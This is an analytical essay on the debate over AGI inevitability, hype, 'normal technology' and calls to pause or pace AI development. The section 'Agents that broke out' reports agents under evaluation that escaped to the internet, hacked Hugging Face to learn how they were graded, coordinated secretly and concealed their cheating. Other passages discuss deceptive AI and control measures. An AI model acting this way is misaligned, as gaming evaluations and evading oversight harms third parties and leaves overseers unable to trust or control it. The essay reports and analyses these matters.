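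Barkett's evidence is more mixed than his conclusion. Altman says that the path to the Intelligence Age "is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett emphasizes the word "path", which suggests to him a destination that existed before anyone chose to go there, but he does not discuss "human will". A reader could take the sentence as a call for people to supply that will, and Altman may well have meant it that way.

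The case against Amodei is weaker. Barkett says Amodei states the teleology directly when he writes that humanity was already headed somewhere, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". However, the destination in that passage is democracy, the rule of law and Enlightenment values, which AI would help humanity reach faster. Amodei may be too confident about democracy, but he doesn't discuss there whether anyone will or should build AGI.

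Two essays are also too few to establish that the companies' position explains the resemblance. Barkett admits that rivals in a new field can have good reasons to settle on the same story, and that he has no comparable company for contrast. His explanation would be weaker if the head of another leading AI company wrote such an essay without the four moves.

He says that close reading can show how an author builds a text, but not whether readers believe it, resist it or understand it differently. He therefore treats the essays as attempts to establish an imaginary and does not claim that they have succeeded. The same limit applies to all the textual studies of AGI talk, and only studies of audiences can show how readers respond.

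Barkett would like public forums where someone identifies the points at which AGI's development could take different paths and presents those paths as choices. He would also require the companies to take part as businesses with their own interests. Both ideas are worth trying even if he has misread Amodei, because a company with billions at stake has an interest to declare, no matter how modestly its chief executive writes.

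### Is fear part of the hype?

The two essays are optimistic, so they are little help in understanding urgent warnings. Belsunces deals with both optimistic promises and urgent warnings. He defines "deep hype" as long-running overpromising about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check the promises today. His paper is theoretical, and he uses statements by prominent people in the field to illustrate nine kinds of uncertainty about AGI, including what the term means, when AGI will arrive, how it will make money, and whether humanity will survive it.

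Belsunces thinks the uncertainty is useful to the people raising money. A company with a vague goal can always say that it is getting closer, without the risk of visibly missing a precise target. He notes a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI for their own purposes as at least $100 billion in profits. This definition is convenient for investors, though profit is a strange measure of intelligence.

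In his account, warnings of existential risk add to the hype just as promises of utopia do, because both assume that AGI will be enormously powerful. He borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that distract from present problems. Company leaders who voice such worries can pose as humanity's guardians. Altman warned the United States Senate about the dangers of AGI in May 2023, and he also sells a remedy through another of his ventures, Worldcoin, which offers an identity and financial system for the age of AI.

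The theory fits Altman well but not the campaigners. Belsunces describes cyberlibertarians as people who reject democratic regulation of markets and technology. He then applies the label to Bostrom, Hinton and Yudkowsky, and says that the hype around existential risk reinforces "calls for unregulated progress". Yet he also cites an article in which Yudkowsky demands that AI development be shut down. His case would be stronger if he objected only to the concentration of control. He observes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky tend to favour centralised approaches to safety, and a person can fear centralised power without believing that it serves the companies.

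The theory is also hard to test, because Belsunces counts predictions that AGI is near or far off, and both hope and fear about it, as parts of the same hype. It isn't clear what someone who sincerely believed AGI to be dangerous could say without adding to the hype. Some of the promises are easier to check than he allows. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and in 2028 people will be able to check whether it has arrived if they can agree on a definition.

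Belsunces misdates the pause letter, which affects his story. He puts it six days after the Senate hearing, but it came out nearly two months before, so it could not have been a response to Altman's testimony.

### "Doom unless we act"

Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR is the most direct attempt to show that risk researchers are determinists. They use a single text to represent each camp, and MIRI's is *The Problem*. They looked for human agency in each text and also asked what future it presents as desirable, who holds power in that future and what part science plays.

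Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in all three texts, and fatalism in MIRI's, even though it demands an off switch. They say that the authors disagree about nearly everything, but that each treats the future as predetermined unless people adopt his or her preferred remedy. They should have been suspicious of their definition, because a future that depends on what people do is not predetermined.

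A fatalist believes that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. A surgeon who tells a patient that she will die without an operation believes the opposite, that the outcome depends on the patient's decision. The surgeon can be very sure of the warning and still unsure whether the patient will die. If the chance of death is 95 per cent without the operation and 10 per cent with it, and the patient is as likely to refuse as to agree, her overall chance of dying is about 53 per cent. When MIRI calls catastrophe virtually certain without drastic action, it is giving a figure like the 95 per cent. Its estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe would also depend on how likely it thinks governments are to act.

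Oldenburg and Papyshev's conclusion has much the same form as the statements they criticise. They warn that deterministic stories will limit democratic imagination and narrow the choice of policies, and say that effective governance requires rejecting those stories. Their warning is not fatalistic, because it proposes a remedy.

Oldenburg and Papyshev define determinism even more loosely when they discuss law. They find "a subtle determinism" in the European Union's AI Act because it sorts AI systems by risk in advance, and more in the American executive order of 2023, which set a threshold based on the computing power used in training. They may be right that such rules are too rigid, since a system classed as low-risk can still do harm in a setting officials did not foresee. But legislators who pass a rule expect it to change what happens, so it is odd to call them determinists for doing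 so. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say they cannot explain how deterministic ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the press or another route. Their survey of policy therefore shows at most a resemblance between the manifestos and the laws.

A narrower complaint about "unless" statements has more force. Someone who says that disaster will follow "unless we act" is usually treating the companies' present conduct as inaction, though the companies act every day by hiring researchers, raising money and training models. Leaving those actions in the background can make building AGI seem like a natural process and stopping it seem like the only real decision, even when the speaker insists that people can stop it.

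Whether a particular warning does this depends on its wording. In the passages that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote, MIRI mostly avoids the mistake. It says that the leading AI companies "are explicitly trying" to make their models pursue goals, and that the labs are not approaching the danger seriously. These sentences have companies and researchers as their subjects. A warning about "the arrival of superintelligence" that never mentioned a company would deserve the complaint much more.

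### Scenarios in which nobody resists

Jedlička makes a related complaint about stories of slow catastrophe, focusing on two accounts from 2025. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that build up until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over more of the work. Jedlička objects that both depict a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", as each problem makes the next one worse.

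He thinks this is bad sociology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and in 2023 the Writers Guild of America fought for protective rules on the use of AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

This criticism is more damaging than the charge of fatalism against MIRI, because it identifies something missing from the scenarios. If a forecaster takes the technology's progress as given and leaves out the people who would oppose it, readers may well conclude that opposition is not an option. In their defence, forecasters may describe what will happen if nobody resists in order to get people to resist. Kulveit and colleagues also give a reason to expect little successful revolt, which is that a state equipped with AI could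 hold off a revolution. Jedlička's examples do not refute this, since he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The historical record therefore supports his claim that people will resist, but gives much less reason to expect them to win.

His larger proposal is that there is a "social singularity", the point at which the expectation of AGI becomes powerful enough to redirect its development before AGI exists. People who expect AGI may speed it up, as the sociology of expectations suggests, but they may also restrict or prevent it. Preventing it would make the prediction self-defeating rather than self-fulfilling. Marx's forecast of class conflict gave some movements a programme and also prompted its opponents to organise against it.

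A prediction may therefore affect listeners differently. An investor who hears that AGI is coming soon has a reason to buy shares, while a citizen who hears that it is coming soon unless governments stop it has a reason to write to a legislator. In the mountain village, the developer's announcement might have led hotel owners to borrow money or brought objectors to the council. Talk of AGI has probably had both kinds of effect, and none of these authors has measured which has been larger.

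## The "normal technology" writers and the test of fast progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, worry mainly that officials who expect superintelligence will make plans for it, which can do harm even if it never comes. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers another way of thinking about AI. They are now expanding it into a book.

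### What "normal" means

The title "AI as Normal Technology" has misled many readers. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal, and they expect it to transform the economy over several decades. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) therefore lists their view separately from the view that AI is mostly hype. Interviewing Narayanan for *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity still feels rather abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, and say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. They mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not like a new species.

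The "normal technology" writers reject technological determinism in their original essay, "especially the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". This rejection is narrower than it sounds, because they also accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In the guide, they say that capabilities are easier to predict than social effects. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who tried in 2021 to describe the next five years of AI and was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. Heilbroner similarly argued that machines develop in a fixed sequence but was cautious about their effects.

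### Why the effects should be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws or changes in how work is organised.

The "normal technology" writers think each stage has its own speed limit. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, took only hours to surpass every human player. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but it took them more than two decades because they could not let the cars crash as often as AlphaZero lost games.

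Products can also fail after passing their tests. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it used the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

People then have to change how they work. A survey found that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but its use took up only between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station opened, because factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and trained workers differently.

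"AI as Normal Technology" does not assume that AI research will slow down. Many readers became more sympathetic to the essay after GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had probably misunderstood it. The two had predicted gradual effects even if capabilities advanced rapidly, so neither a weak new model nor a sudden breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view.

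### Keeping control

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to discuss power rather than intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools. AI is one of these tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it could be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with its help.

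On this view, greater capability makes AI systems dangerous only if it brings them more power, and people can prevent that. A company can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, limit its access to what it needs for the job, and install the equivalent of a circuit breaker. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI in these ways. They think market forces will drive most of the change, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They again cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit.

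They admit that markets worked less well for social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. They also leave military AI out of the essay. This is a large omission because Dafoe's argument that competition forces people to adopt a technology is strongest for armies.

Narayanan and Kapoor take least seriously the risk that an advanced AI might pursue the wrong goal to the point of catastrophe. In a standard thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the world's resources to make them. They reply that nobody would give such a system that much power. If a robot robbed a shop when sent out for paperclips, its owners would stop using it long before anyone considered putting it in charge of a factory. They acknowledge that an AI might behave well only until it gained power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and think developers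 can learn to detect it.

They call this risk "speculative", meaning that it may be zero and that further research could show this. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements then showed that it would miss. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published the rival scenario *AI 2027*, objects to giving such risks a low priority. The asteroid supports this objection, since astronomers had to keep measuring it because they did not yet know that it would miss.

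### Superintelligence as a fixed point

Narayanan and Kapoor's main charge is about policy. Someone who expects an uncontrollable superintelligence will want few people to have powerful AI, and may support licences for developers or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor call these policies nonproliferation and think they are hard to enforce, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. The policies also concentrate power, and if everyone depends on a few models, a flaw in one affects everyone.

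Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put the defences in email filters and browsers rather than in the model. They would also fund early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers and strengthen the free press. Many of these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be, but they concede that encouraging open models, which is good policy if AI is normal, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Since each side's remedy can worsen the danger the other fears, they don't think governments can simply compromise between the two.

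Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating superintelligence as a certainty that all policy must be planned around. The ethicists mainly object to who makes the decisions and who profits. In *The AGI Mythology*, for instance, the AI Now Institute describes AGI as central to companies' pitch to investors. Narayanan and Kapoor instead treat belief in superintelligence as a sincere worldview, whose adherents may not notice that another exists. The two groups still share some concerns. On the harm that AI could gradually do to society, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their "concern is simply about the current path of capitalism". A reviewer for Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, also notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

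Narayanan and Kapoor also call one development inevitable. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they urge governments to prepare for the time when dangerous capabilities "inevitably become widely available". They have better evidence for this than most people who use the word, since they estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. But open models are available because companies choose to release them and governments choose to let them, so anyone who objects to calling AGI inevitable should be equally suspicious of this claim.

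Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, makes a similar complaint about policy but relies much more on scepticism about AGI. In the subtitle of his journal article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". In an earlier version for the Internet Governance Project, he attributed predictions of doom to three fallacies: believing that a machine could have general intelligence like a person's, crediting machines with human goals such as self-preservation, and overestimating the power that superior calculation would bring. If he is right, governments have nothing to decide about AGI itself. The arrival of very capable machines would seriously weaken his charge of distraction, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience.

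### What the two sides agreed

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027* with him. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Before the statement, some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop and were surprised to find none.

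They agreed on eleven points, including that outside auditors should examine the most advanced systems, that governments need more expertise, and that nobody should give today's AI control of critical systems. They also agreed that a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous, and that nobody has solved alignment.

The points about evidence are more useful for testing the two views. All the authors agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI". They defined this as systems that can learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, but faster and more cheaply. They all thought that AI might match human experts on most existing benchmarks, including the third version of the ARC-AGI test, by 2027 or 2028, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

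In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They do not expect this, because they think building strong AGI will require slow learning from the real world. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the statement gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

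Both sides therefore expected high benchmark scores and slow adoption, at least for a few years, so the latest score or survey of disappointed managers is little evidence for one side over the other.

### Capabilities in 2026

The scores have risen very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up. The model scored 99.9 per cent on another set-up, which used memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models and did not claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

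METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in 2025. By May, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer, and in March a correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs.

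In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Narayanan, reached a similar conclusion. They criticised Google for claiming that a "single prompt" had been enough, when the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that AI agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

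One of the original essay's predictions already looks doubtful. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This result doesn't quite refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test of this kind on the grounds that people often give to charity willingly.

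The disagreement about AI research is harder to settle. *Is This the Singularity?* cites Anthropic's report that its models wrote 80 per cent of its new code in May 2026, which could be an early sign of AI improving itself. But research involves more than writing code. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor list this work under the heading "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". The "yet" is sensible, since two cases cannot show much about next year's agents.

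### Agents that broke out

The incidents of 2026 are a more serious test of the normal technology view because they concern control. In July, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recounts that the agents communicated secretly on message boards and covered up their cheating.

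In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor say that many security specialists blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions, while AI safety researchers saw a crisis of alignment. They think both groups have a point. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, but that more capable agents will need better methods, and companies will have to be made to use them. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

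The researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is far more alarmed. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main things missing were the ambition to take over and the idea that humans were obstacles. Those are big differences, but the similarities are still worrying. Breakthrough Journal's writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They may be right, and Mueller would presumably agree, but Hugging Face needed protection from the agents either way.

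The attack is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. They wrote in their 2025 guide that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, "not when it is developed", which gives institutions many chances to step in. But these agents did their damage while a company was still testing them. Someone could call the test a kind of deployment, but then nobody outside the company has a chance to step in beforehand.

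They had also written that controlling AI without solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later, they call control an unsolved problem and say they are "cautiously optimistic" if companies and governments invest enough. To their credit, they explain in the new essay how the evidence has changed their views on safety.

None of this shows that AI is beyond human control. If known precautions would have worked, the attack happened partly because people at OpenAI did not take them. OpenAI also later paused some of its training. The incidents count against the assumption that firms will take sensible precautions for commercial reasons, and so strengthen the case for making firms take them.

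### Slow adoption and distant forecasts

The use of AI in the economy looks much more like what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. One would expect this gap if only the coding part of the job had become easier.

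The journalist Derek Thompson accepts this account of the economy but asks what follows if the normal view is wrong. He worries especially about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal with a new hacking tool doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. Their case on misuse must therefore depend on defenders benefiting more from AI than attackers do, and they admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

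Expert forecasts also give the sceptics some support. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely it was that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Their median estimate was 80 per cent, and the median date, assuming that happens, was 2050. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

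Critics also cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76 per cent of respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would yield AGI. The survey is a useful record of what researchers believed at the time, but it predates the results from 2026. Respondents were also judging the methods of the day, and someone can think those inadequate while expecting better ones soon.

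### The claim that survives

The sceptical claim that AGI refers to no imminent technology is weaker than it was in early 2025, because models now complete tasks that take skilled people two working days, even if they fail half the time. The objection that AGI is poorly defined has held up better. One model received two very different scores on the same day on a test with "AGI" in its name, and the test's makers would not say that either score meant AGI.

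None of these results affects the choice claim. Narayanan and Kapoor accept it even for the future they think least likely, saying that human and political agency could produce the world of *AI 2027*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, combines it with a confident forecast. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he announced that "superintelligence is arriving" and urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable.

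Fast progress may, however, change when people have to choose. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to concentrate on deployment, where institutions have the most practice. That is good advice for a tool that takes decades to spread through the economy. But if a system could do virtually everything humans can, and might escape during testing, the most important decision would be whether to train it.

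## The risk researchers' reply: a warning is not a prophecy

Many risk researchers would agree that the decision to train such a system matters most. They reply that they have spent years asking people to face that decision, and that they would not campaign against something they thought was bound to happen.

### The conditional argument

Risk researchers who give the most urgent warnings argue that disaster is likely if companies build AGI under present conditions, so nobody should build it under those conditions. That conclusion is advice, which would be pointless if nobody could follow it.

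Anyone who recommends a treaty as a way of preventing AGI must believe that AGI's arrival depends partly on what governments do. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of someone building AGI is 0.8 if governments sign no treaty against it and 0.3 if they do, and that AGI, once built, has a 0.2 chance of causing a disaster. The treaty then lowers the risk of disaster from 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2) to 0.06 (0.3 × 0.2). If the chance of AGI were instead fixed at 0.8 whatever governments did, the risk would be 0.16 with or without the treaty.

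Like the surgeon's overall estimate for her patient, a forecast of AGI depends partly on what the forecaster expects people to decide. Suppose a campaigner puts the chance of AGI at 0.3 with the treaty and 0.8 without it. If she gives the treaty a one-in-ten chance, her overall forecast is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.75. She will sound sure that AGI is coming, but her forecast reflects her doubt that governments will agree to the treaty, and it would fall if they did. Something like this happened in July 2026, after more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to prepare for a possible slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that Kokotajlo revised his published probabilities largely because of the letter, and became more optimistic that people would choose wisely.

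Listeners can also infer a condition that a warning leaves unstated. The prophet Jonah told the people of Nineveh, without conditions, that their city would fall in forty days, but they repented and the city survived. A speaker who wants people to treat a date for AGI as conditional would still do better to state the condition.

The example assumes that a treaty would leave the chance of disaster at 0.2 if someone built AGI anyway. Opponents of slowing down argue that restrictions would mostly hold back careful developers, letting a less careful one build AGI first. If they are right, AGI would be less likely under the treaty but more dangerous. With these figures, the treaty would still reduce the overall risk unless the chance of disaster if AGI is built rose above about 0.53. That could happen, so people who recommend a treaty need to say who would obey it.

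The critics' charge still applies to some people who issue warnings. A researcher might think that nothing can change the 0.8 chance that AGI arrives, but that better safety work could halve the chance of disaster if it does, from 0.2 to 0.1. The overall risk would then fall from 0.16 to 0.08, so she has an excellent reason to sound the alarm even though she regards AGI's arrival as beyond anyone's control.

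### Pause, pacing and prohibition

People who want to restrain AI development propose three kinds of restraint. A pause halts development for a time, such as the six months the 2023 letter called for. Pacing controls the speed of development without halting it. A prohibition bars development until stated conditions are met, and they may never be met.

A prohibition would lower the 0.8. Pacing would mostly lower the 0.2, because developers would still build AGI but would do it more slowly and, with luck, more carefully. A pause could lower either number, depending on what people decided when it ended.

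If pacing halved the chance of disaster, the overall risk would be 0.08, close to the 0.06 under the treaty. Someone who cares only about avoiding disaster might see little difference between the two policies, but the difference would matter a great deal to someone who does not want AGI at all, because its chance of arriving would be 80 per cent under pacing and 30 per cent under the treaty.

### Campaigning to stop

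In 2022, even people who feared AI rarely proposed slowing it down. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, described this attitude in her essay "Let's think about slowing down AI". In the conversations she parodied, people who feared extinction were ready to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, but thought it delusional to hope that humans might coordinate to avoid building a dangerous one. She wrote that many people saw technology as an inevitable path, and any attempt to slow it as futile and extreme. Her account is good evidence for the critics because she was describing her own circle.

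Grace replied that the world leaves most possible technologies alone and often neglects valuable ones. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, when bacterial illnesses were killing around 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin shows that people can be slow to develop even a valuable technology, but it is a less useful precedent for stopping one that has already attracted hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

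She also questioned whether competition forces developers to race. In her simplest model of an arms race, a player loses one unit by building weapons, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then added a chance that building destroys everything, in which case both players lose ten units. If that chance is 50 per cent, a player who builds alone loses one unit on average, so holding back is better if the other player also holds back. If the other player builds, a player loses ten units by holding back and an average of six by building, so building is better. With her payoffs, players should always build when the chance of ruin is below 45 per cent and never build when it is above 90 per cent. In between, each should do what the other does.

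Grace admitted that she had made up these numbers. Still, the model shows how a warning could prevent AGI without any treaty. A developer who comes to believe that the chance of ruin is very high has a selfish reason to stop, even if rivals carry on. She was tentative about policy, claiming only that people should think hard about slowing down before dismissing it.

MIRI is much less tentative, but its warning is also conditional. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean superintelligence built with anything like current methods, and they want governments to prevent it by international treaty. MIRI's essay "The Problem", which proposes an off switch, follows the same reasoning. MIRI puts the chance of disaster if superintelligence is built close to 1, compared with 0.2 in the example above. The overall risk is then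 almost the same as the chance that someone builds it, so preventing that is nearly the only remedy worth having, and it is the only one MIRI offers. Critics who find this too narrow would need to dispute the estimate, since the remedy follows from it.

The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, is a single sentence that makes no forecast. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

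The journalist Garrison Lovely attacks the idea of inevitability directly in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). The essay's subheading, "Technology happens because people make it happen", is a reply to Sam Altman's 2019 statement that "technology happens because it is possible". Lovely takes extinction seriously, and compares AGI to a new species that might treat humanity as people building a dam treat an anthill in the way. He fears AGI as much as many risk researchers do, but he also argues, as the critics do, that building it is a choice.

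Fernando Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, objects to the word "inevitable" because it sets no time limit. Almost anything will happen eventually, including human extinction, but that is no reason to bring it about now. He compares this to reasoning that since he will die someday, he may as well die today. He suggests attaching a number of years, so that someone who calls AGI "5-inevitable" has to defend the claim that nobody can prevent it for five years. Borretti thinks that claim is false and that governments must prevent superintelligence.

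Borretti also criticizes his own side, saying that many people in AI safety, perhaps most, believe superintelligence is both inevitable and wonderful if it "goes right". His example is unemployment. If machines did every job, governments might support people with a basic income, but a state that no longer needed its citizens' work might stop caring what happened to them. Borretti says that people who think superintelligence is inevitable respond by proposing laws and institutions to restrain the state, without considering the option of never making everyone economically useless.

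Borretti has not counted how many people think this way, and he is guessing when he says what a typical safety organisation's website "probably" contains. But his account matches what Grace reported four years earlier. Soares wants a ban, yet Borretti quotes him calling aligned superintelligence "our best bet" for turning the universe's resources into flourishing. Like Yudkowsky's hope of reaching the stars, this allows for building it later.

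### Slowing down without stopping

The most prominent appeals of 2026 came from inside the companies and asked for less. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of AI development.

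The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and their views on a pause varied. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause". Mowshowitz quotes one OpenAI employee who was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. Another, Micah Carroll, thought that the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Both could sign because the letter was about acquiring the means to slow down and did not commit anyone to using them.

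The signatories think competition makes it too risky for any company or country to slow down alone, but they don't think it stops all of them from slowing down together. They are therefore saying that AI development won't slow down unless companies and countries act together. Their position is odd, because some of them are automating the AI research that they warn may soon become automatic. By one count, which used employee numbers from LinkedIn, about 4 per cent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division signed. But many of those who signed were senior, and people in posts such as chief scientist have more options than most if they think the work is going too fast.

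Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked companies to slow down now. He proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he hopes it will gain a year or two for work on alignment. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying such weak models for this purpose would have been like investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

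Amodei plainly believes that people's choices affect the outcome. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risks depend on what developers and governments do, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He proposes legislation that would include speed limits to keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. In the terms of the worked example, he wants to lower the 0.2 without changing the 0.8. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

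Someone who calls stopping AI development "undesirable" has considered whether to build AI and chosen yes. Critics may dislike that answer, but they cannot accuse him of hiding the question. Calling a stop "infeasible", however, suggests that his answer makes no difference.

The texts also disagree about who should make the decisions.

| Text | What it asks for | What it assumes about arrival | Who would decide |
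|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, 2022 | Serious thought about slowing AI down | Depends on choices that people make under weaker economic pressure than many believe | Researchers, companies and governments, with or without a central agreement |
| MIRI, 2025 | A ban on superintelligence | Likely unless governments prevent it | Governments, by treaty |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | A prohibition until two conditions hold | Preventable, with no date given | Scientists and the public, each with a veto |
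| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | The means to slow development later | Faster progress is a real risk, and nobody can slow it alone | The American government and others, in ways still to be settled |
| Amodei, 2026 | Slower progress now, without a halt | Development continues, but its pace and safety can change | Companies and outside evaluators first, then governments |

### Speed and destination

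In 2023, Gebru and her co-authors complained about a race in which "our only choice is how fast to run". Their complaint was mostly unfair to the pause letter, but it fits the 2026 appeals much better.

The signatories of the employees' letter want the option of buying time "to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". They introduce this list with the words "To realize AI's potential", and everything on it is preparation for going ahead. A reader who would rather not go ahead could perhaps support the delay, but nothing else in the letter.

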